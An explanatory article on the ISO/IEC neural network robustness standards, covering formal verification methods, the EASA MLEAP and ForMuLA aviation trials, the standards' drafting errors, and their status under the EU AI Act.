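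These variables act as switches for the ReLUs. Suppose that z = x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.1 and 1.1, as it does at e = 0.3. A switch d, which is either 0 or 1, then expresses h₂ = max(0, z) exactly:

h₂ ≥ 0, h₂ ≥ z, h₂ ≤ z + 0.1(1 − d), h₂ ≤ 1.1d

The constraints force h₂ to equal z when d = 1 and to equal zero when d = 0. The solver minimises the margin in both cases and finds 0.4 for d = 1 and 1.4 for d = 0, so the true minimum is 0.4.

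The difficulty grows with the number of ReLUs, because each can be on or off. Thirty of them give more than a billion combinations. Good solvers can rule out most of these without trying each one, but not in the worst case. AZSTAND states that complete verifiers are not effective for networks that are highly accurate on complex data. Solvers also have to approximate smooth functions such as the sigmoid, which are too complicated to encode exactly.

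Abstract interpretation gives up some precision for speed. According to Part 2, boxes, which extend intervals to many dimensions, can handle networks with millions of neurons in a few seconds but are often too imprecise to prove the desired property. More elaborate shapes, such as zonotopes and polyhedra, preserve some links between quantities. Semidefinite relaxations are even more precise but do not scale to large networks.

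### Reachability analysis and model checking

Reachability analysis is used for networks that act repeatedly, where a proof about one output is not enough. It divides the possible situations into small cells. For each cell, a solver finds every action the network might choose, and a model of the environment gives the range of situations that could follow. The engineer repeats this for a number of time steps.

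Suppose, as an invented example, that two aircraft are 100 to 110 metres apart in height, and that the network may advise either "hold" or "climb" within that cell. If holding changes nothing and climbing adds 20 metres, the next separation will be 100 to 110 metres or 120 to 130. A simple analysis combines these into one range of 100 to 130 metres, which includes separations that cannot occur. If none of the recorded ranges includes a collision, none can happen within the modelled time, but if any does, the result is inconclusive. Where the environment is partly random, the method instead gives an upper limit on the probability of reaching the bad states.

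The proof applies only where the model of the environment is accurate. If the model assumes that pilots follow the advice within five seconds, the guarantee does not cover a pilot who takes ten.

Model checking usually means exploring all the states that a model can reach and testing them against a specification. Part 2 describes it more abstractly, as a way to prove that the formal expression of a theory is valid under an interpretation. Its first example is a "theory of the family", which checks the relation between parent and child for every pair of people. This description is logically correct but offers little help to someone who needs to verify a neural network.

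The passage on recurrent networks, which process sequences and keep an internal memory, is more useful. Such a network can have infinitely many internal states, so an engineer trains a finite "shadow model" to imitate it and checks that model instead. The results apply to the network only as far as the shadow model imitates it accurately.

### Networks and data that the methods can handle

Part 2's introduction describes formal methods as applicable to all types of neural network, despite problems of scale. Its later summary makes the narrower claim that at least one method can analyse the most common architectures and data types. Part 2 also describes most modern networks as piecewise linear, meaning they consist of flat pieces joined at edges, like the worked example. This description fits many image classifiers but not transformers, the design behind current language models. Transformers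 use self-attention, in which different parts of the input determine one another's weight. This involves multiplying two varying quantities, and Part 2 identifies self-attention as the hardest part of a transformer to verify.

The engineer must also be able to express the perturbation as a function with at least one bounded parameter. Blur is straightforward, because a known formula computes each blurred pixel from its neighbours. Raindrops on a lens are harder, and Part 2 suggests laying artificial drops over the image with a mask. In language, it is simple to add noise to a recording but harder to add a word to a sentence without changing its meaning. In graph data, such as a network of bank transfers, the features of each point can vary continuously, but a link is either present or absent, so it needs special methods.

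### Uses across the life cycle

Part 2 gives guidance for four of the seven stages in the ISO/IEC life cycle: design and development, verification and validation, deployment, and operation. During design, a developer can use relevance to find out which features the network has learned. The developer can also use sensitivity to find classes that the network separates poorly, by drawing a small domain around each test example and enlarging it until the output for one class starts to overtake the output for another. If cars and vans overlap much sooner than cars and aeroplanes, the training set probably needs more pictures of vans.

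At the validation stage, AZSTAND states that formal methods do not replace statistical tests or field trials. Engineers can rarely cover the whole domain, so they choose parts of it and justify the choice. This is simple for a function of two numbers with known limits, but much harder for medical images of 100 by 100 pixels, because organs vary in size and shape between people. For these images, the engineer can vary something a doctor would understand, such as background brightness.

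A proof can stop holding when the network is deployed, because most verifiers assume arithmetic without rounding and their guarantees do not extend to the calculations a chip performs. Rounding makes the result depend on the order of operations. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, for example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) give slightly different results. Compilers may reorder operations, and engineers may reduce the precision to save memory. Under Part 2, the developer identifies such changes and bounds their effect. Where a verifier cannot calculate the bound, the developer supplies one and documents the assumption behind it. Most of these changes would not invalidate a proof with a margin of 0.6, but they might invalidate one with a margin of 0.0002. The Part 3 draft refers to Part 2 for details of these changes.

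Once the system is in use, the main constraint is computing power, since analysing a network takes far more of it than running the network does. A verifier cannot check every output of a network that produces ten a second, so the operator checks a selection. Stability tends to be greater around inputs that the network classifies correctly, so a fall in stability can be a sign that the inputs have drifted from the intended domain. The operator can then raise an alarm or switch to a safe mode. If the network continues to learn, the developer compares each new version with the previous one on criteria chosen in advance.

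### From the ballot draft to the published text

The free previews of the 2022 ballot draft and the published standard end at the same point in clause 5, so they allow a comparison of only the definitions and the first two properties. There, the committee made several provisions stricter. In the draft, a domain "needs to be" determined by clearly defined attributes, and networks "need to" have performed the same tasks for a fair comparison. The committee changed both to "shall", which made them requirements. It also weakened the claim that checking stability shows whether performance "will" hold too, changing "will" to "can".

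The list of definitions grew from 10 to 18, with additions including transformers, relevance and reachability. The committee also added an abbreviation for graph neural networks. It probably added or expanded the later material on transformers and graphs at the same time.

Some of the rewriting introduced mistakes. The draft explained sensitivity as responding to informative changes in the input. In the published note, a more sensitive network is "less likely to change its outputs when input changes are informative", which contradicts the definition directly above it. The note on stability has the same structure and correctly uses "less likely", so somebody probably copied the phrase and forgot to reverse it.

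The entry for "model checking" has a similar history. The draft defined "model", in the context of model checking, as a "formal expression of a theory". The published version uses the context label as the term itself, so it defines model checking, a verification method, as a "formal expression of a theory". Another note gives the ReLU as an example of a linear function, although it is only piecewise linear. If it were linear, a network built from such units would reduce to a single linear formula, leaving little to verify.

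These errors are more troublesome for a lawyer or an auditor who copies a definition from the standard into a contract than for a specialist, who will notice and disregard them. The Azerbaijani translation repeats the mistake about sensitivity. The ISO/IEC catalogue page for Part 2 shows only the first edition, with no corrigendum or amendment.

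## Use in aviation, standing in European law, and criticism

Aviation engineers have tried many of the methods in the series on networks intended for practical use. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) managed one such project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), from May 2022 to May 2024. According to slides by EASA (2024), the EU's research programme paid the project's €1.475 million budget. The project aimed to find concrete ways for a company to satisfy EASA's guidance on machine learning.

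### MLEAP and its authors

Three organisations carried out MLEAP: Airbus Protect, a safety consultancy owned by Airbus; LNE, the French national testing laboratory; and Numalis, which was responsible for the robustness task. The agenda in MLEAP Consortium's *MLEAP Project* (2023) lists Ioualalen as the presenter of the task's progress in May 2023, and Numalis' *MLEAP project* identifies him as the leader of the company's team.

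The robustness chapter of the final report takes its descriptions of formal and empirical methods from Parts 1 and 2 and sets out Part 1's six-step workflow. The editor of the standards was therefore helping to assess methods against his own standards, and his company's product, Saimple, was among the tools. This means the report is not independent evidence, although two other organisations shared responsibility for it and several of the published results are unfavourable to Saimple.

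In its guidance, EASA asks applicants to analyse the stability of the training process, then verify the trained network's stability and its robustness in adverse conditions. Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues explain in the *MLEAP Final Report* that EASA uses "stability" for regular inputs and "robustness" for adverse ones, while ISO/IEC tend to call both "robustness".

### Craters and heartbeats

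One trial used a small classifier that looks for craters in 32-by-32-pixel greyscale images to help land a spacecraft. The MLEAP Consortium adapted ERAN, an academic verifier based on abstract interpretation, and let the brightness of every pixel vary by one step, then by two. The table shows for how many of the 1,312 images each type of shape produced a proof.

| Change allowed in every pixel | Zonotopes | Polytopes |
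|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 1,129 (86%) | 1,212 (92%) |
| 2 steps | 72 (5%) | 157 (12%) |

The cause of the collapse is uncertain, though it looks alarming because a change of two steps out of 256 is invisible to the eye. At two steps, polytopes proved the network robust on at least 85 images where zonotopes could not, so those failures came from the looser zonotope method, not the network. The other 1,155 images remain undecided. An attack that searches for counterexamples would show how many of them reveal a real weakness in the network, and EASA's slides list that comparison as future work.

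The consortium had more success with perturbations that a lander's camera would encounter. Gamma radiation can leave a bright line across an image, so the engineers let only the pixels along a line vary. For 618 of 1,228 images (50%), they proved that the label would stay the same however bright the line was. Reflections in the lens can produce a halo, and they proved the same for 410 images (33%) with halos of up to 10 steps.

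With the brightest lines, the proofs covered 68% of one class of image and 25% of the other. The consortium inferred that the network had not trained adequately on the second class. This is plausible, but looser bounds on that class would produce the same pattern.

To examine the training process, the engineers removed some of the roughly 1,000 training images and retrained the network. Accuracy fell sharply once they had removed about 10% of the images, then recovered when they removed a few more. The first batch mostly showed craters from directly above, and the second mostly showed craters at a slant. The network had apparently learned these as two separate kinds of crater, and the second removal restored the balance between them. This test was statistical, and the consortium considers formal methods unsuitable for examining training because training algorithms are probably too large to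 analyse.

Another trial applied Saimple to a network that sorts heartbeats into five classes. At the larger of two perturbations, more than two thirds of the inputs in one class were unstable. Some of the unstable recordings were mislabeled in the dataset, and the analysis helped to find these errors.

### Aircraft damage and radio calls

The most demanding image trial involved an aircraft damage detector that uses YOLOv5, a common design with more than 21 million parameters (values set during training). The consortium replaced the detector's smooth function, SiLU, which takes a verifier a lot of computation to approximate, with one made of two straight lines. This made the analysis faster but changed the detector's performance. On a small test set, average precision, a score that combines precision and recall, rose from 52% to 80% for one kind of dent and fell from 67% to 15% for another.

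Saimple then analysed 48 images, with noise confined to a patch on and around each detected object. Each analysis took about half an hour. When the pixels could change by one step, every detection was stable, including the wrong ones. With larger changes, the bounds became too loose to be meaningful.

For adverse conditions, the engineers returned to the original SiLU version and used ordinary testing. They added blur, noise and extra brightness to 522 images, and performance dropped for both kinds of dent under motion blur and under extra brightness. The proofs and the tests therefore concern different versions of the detector, whereas an applicant for approval would need both kinds of evidence about the same version. Neither version was close to ready for service, with the slides listing 41% for lightning strikes and 62% for dents against a target of 95%.

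The consortium also analysed Wav2Vec, a transformer that turns air traffic control recordings into text and has 317 million parameters in its large version. It said that, to its knowledge, this was a world first. Saimple calculated which moments of a recording influenced each word in the transcript. The engineers found that the network used parts of the recording far from the word, which they partly expected because it is designed to use context. They said they could not yet interpret such results properly or use them to improve the system.

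The project could not test the stability of training for the large version, because a single training run on its server would have taken an estimated 2,000 days. An auditor repeating the test might need access to the applicant's computers.

The project took its framework from Parts 1 and 2, so its overall recommendation to combine methods was to be expected. Galibert and colleagues rate formal methods as suitable for assessing the stability of a trained network, but "doable but locally" for scale.

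The comparison of tools deserves less trust, because the maker of one of them helped write it, and it is no substitute for running all of them on the same networks. The consortium ranked Saimple and PyRAT, a tool from the French research organisation CEA, as the most scalable, able to process networks with tens of millions of parameters. It also named Saimple as the only tool for formal analysis of relevance. It graded each tool on its ability to use the underlying method, its documentation and the consortium's "general knowledge of the tool".

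EASA drew on the work's first findings for the guidance it issued in March 2024, and EASA (2024) expected the final report to support its rulemaking on AI. According to its disclaimer, the report expresses its authors' opinions and does not bind the agency.

### ForMuLA

A year before MLEAP ended, EASA completed a smaller study of formal methods with Collins Aerospace, a manufacturer of aircraft equipment. Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance (ForMuLA), published in April 2023, examined a network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing will last. Ground crews would use the estimate to plan maintenance. EASA reports that formal methods, supported by statistical techniques, could help check data quality, the network's stability and robustness, and whether the network behaves as intended. It also states that the tools need further development in "scalability and applicability".

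*Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* (2023), a conference paper on the same kind of network, covers properties such as stability and monotonicity. Monotonicity means that the output moves in only one direction as an input grows. For example, if stronger vibration is a sign of wear, the estimated life should never rise as vibration increases. Checking this over the whole domain was a heavy task for existing tools, so the engineers made the calculation manageable by reducing it to a representative set of cases. The assurance therefore depends partly on how representative those cases are, as it does in statistical testing.

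Numalis was not a partner in ForMuLA, which makes the study a useful check on MLEAP. However, Collins Aerospace had a commercial interest in ForMuLA, and its slides on the project list "positioning Collins as a tech leader in the area" among the goals (Collins Aerospace, 2023). The two studies are also linked, since EASA intended ForMuLA as an input to MLEAP's robustness task. Even so, the finding that scale was a problem is fairly good evidence, because both companies reported it despite their interest in promoting formal methods.

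### How far the proofs scale

In the introduction to Part 2, ISO/IEC describe formal methods as applicable to all types of neural network despite problems of scale. MLEAP supports this in a weak sense, because Saimple could process a large detector and a speech transformer. But Saimple proved little of use about the damage detector, because its proofs covered changes of no more than one brightness step in a small patch, far less than a cloud passing over the hangar would cause.

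Even that narrow proof covers more images than anyone could test. According to *NN Local Stability for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance* (2024), formal work on robustness has focused mainly on small local perturbations of this sort.

MLEAP may also understate what other verifiers could do. The consortium noted that α,β-CROWN had performed very well in the 2021 round of VNN-COMP, a competition for neural network verifiers, but selected Saimple, ERAN and nnenum for its own trials. Saimple failed on larger perturbations when run on one server, and other tools might have handled them.

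Newcomb and Ochoa's *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning*, a survey of research from 2020 to mid-2025, also found persistent problems with large and complex models, and little real-world validation.

The consortium also found that most tools could not easily handle language models because nobody had properly defined local robustness for them, a problem that faster computers would not solve. The shape of the input domain can cause trouble too. If an engineer specifies only the lowest and highest values of altitude and air pressure, the resulting box includes high pressure at high altitude, which never occurs, and a verifier may fail because of those impossible inputs. Liu, in *Practical Formal Verification of Industrial Neural Networks in Aerospace*, instead proposes a convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains all the given points. Current verifiers can work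 with such shapes directly.

The claim in Part 2 is therefore defensible as a statement about which networks an engineer can analyse. But a buyer could easily take it to mean that an engineer can prove those networks safe, and the aviation trials do not support that.

### Article 15 and European adoption

Article 15 of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. They must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) point out in *Lost in Vagueness* that Article 15 contains no metrics or acceptable limits. The Act affects aircraft indirectly, because the EU must take these requirements into account when it makes aviation rules.

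The Act leaves the detail to harmonised standards. These are voluntary, but if a provider follows one, the authorities presume that its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers (the "presumption of conformity"). In May 2023, CEN and its electrical counterpart, CENELEC, accepted the Commission's request for such standards. They were due by 30 April 2025, but by November 2025, when Tamponi and colleagues published their paper, they were expected in early 2026.

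CEN and CENELEC adopted Part 1 as a European technical report in December 2023. Following a technical report cannot create a presumption of conformity, so Tamponi and colleagues overstate Part 1's position when they at one point call it a "harmonised standard". Part 2 does contain requirements, but CEN and CENELEC had not adopted it as of November 2025, although their AI committee, JTC 21, had collaborated on the text. JTC 21 was also planning an AI trustworthiness framework that would cover robustness among other subjects, and two specifications for computer vision and language processing.

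Numalis has predicted that the European requirements will rely heavily on the series. The adoption of Part 1 and the collaboration on Part 2 offer some support for this, and the trustworthiness framework could still refer to Parts 2 and 3 for its methods. But in November 2025 only Part 1 had a European status, and it contains no requirements. The prediction was a reasonable hope at that point, but customers should not have treated it as a description of the law.

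Outside the EU, Russia and Azerbaijan have national versions of Parts 1 and 2 respectively.

### The criticism by Tamponi and colleagues

Tamponi and colleagues argue that robustness is not a fixed property of a system. An assessor first has to decide which aspect of performance must stay stable ("robustness of what"). A video filter for children should let through as little harmful material as possible, even if it also blocks some harmless videos. A shop may accept false alarms to catch more thieves. The assessor then has to decide what that performance must be stable against ("robustness to what"), which depends on the use, the data and the type of model.

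They illustrate this with two networks that detect disease in medical images. One detects kidney cancer in tissue samples, and its developers tested it with six kinds of adversarial attack, each at three strengths. The other detects signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays. Its developers trained it on images from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on American ones to see whether it worked on a different population. Both teams measured the area under the ROC curve, but their tests otherwise had little in common, so a standard that only required them to "test robustness" would have given them little guidance.

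Against this background, Tamponi and colleagues make several complaints about the series:

- It is generic, and leaves providers to interpret it as they like.
- It covers only neural networks.
- It treats neural networks as one uniform block, whatever their architecture, application or operating constraints.
- Copyright restricts access to standards, so researchers often rely on other definitions.

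The last complaint is right. People who have to obey a law should have free access to the documents that explain how to comply with it.

The complaint about neural networks is also correct, but Tamponi and colleagues weaken it by listing "supervised" and "generative" models among the systems that the series leaves largely uncovered, since many of those models are neural networks. The real gap is in models such as decision trees and support vector machines. The MLEAP Consortium saw no major problem in adapting many of the formal methods to other kinds of model, but said most of this work remained to be done. SC 42's preliminary Part 5 would address the gap if it goes ahead.

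The criticism of uniformity applies better to Part 1 than to Part 2, which deals separately with several architectures and data types. Tamponi and colleagues cover Part 2 in a single clause in their account of the series.

### General and sector standards

The complaint that the series is generic is the most serious because it concerns the documents' purpose. The Commission's request to CEN and CENELEC calls for verifiable technical specifications, with at least a range of options for providers and guidance on applying them. It also allows for sector-specific specifications. Tamponi and colleagues doubt that general standards alone can meet this request.

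The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research service, took a different view in a 2024 report by Josep Soler Garrido and others. According to Tamponi and colleagues, Soler Garrido and his colleagues favour a few general requirements, with sector rules only where strictly necessary, and expect the general requirements to be "sufficiently prescriptive and clear" for specific uses. Tamponi and colleagues consider this combination hardly feasible.

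A general standard may not be able to set numbers for every industry, but it can require every provider to describe the domain, choose the perturbations, set a limit in advance and record the result. It is also worth keeping because suppliers often sell to several industries, and separate standards for each would define the same terms differently, as EASA and ISO/IEC already do with "stability". Each new standard would also need experts to write it, and they are already scarce.

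Tamponi and colleagues would also keep a general layer. They propose adding standards for each domain that list the relevant perturbations, and a public repository of good practice to which providers could contribute new methods. MLEAP is a partial example of how the layers could fit together. The methods came from the series, the objectives from EASA, and the radiation lines and halos from engineers who knew the application. The repository is a good idea for keeping up with research, but someone would have to judge the submissions, or it would become another place for vendors to promote their own tools.

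The draft of Part 3, dated a month after the criticism, addresses part of it. Its documentation rules require an organisation to specify "robustness to what" in writing, and its tests cover the two concerns in the medical examples, adversarial attacks and a change of population. It still covers only neural networks, does not list perturbations for particular sectors and leaves the thresholds to the organisation. Tamponi and colleagues cite earlier work by Soler Garrido and others on the need for guidance on setting thresholds, and the draft offers little help to a company setting them for the first time.

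### Citation and application

Tamponi and colleagues cite the series without applying it. They take a definition, a list of metrics and the division of methods into statistical, formal and empirical from Part 1, then argue that the series is inadequate. MLEAP's engineers ran tests with methods that Parts 1 and 2 describe, but MLEAP was a research project and did not certify any aircraft system.

Nothing can be certified against Part 1, but an audit against Part 2 is possible in principle, and Numalis sells validation on that basis. A customer should check that such an audit identifies the exact version of the network, the domain, the stability criterion and the verifier, and that it counts the inconclusive results.
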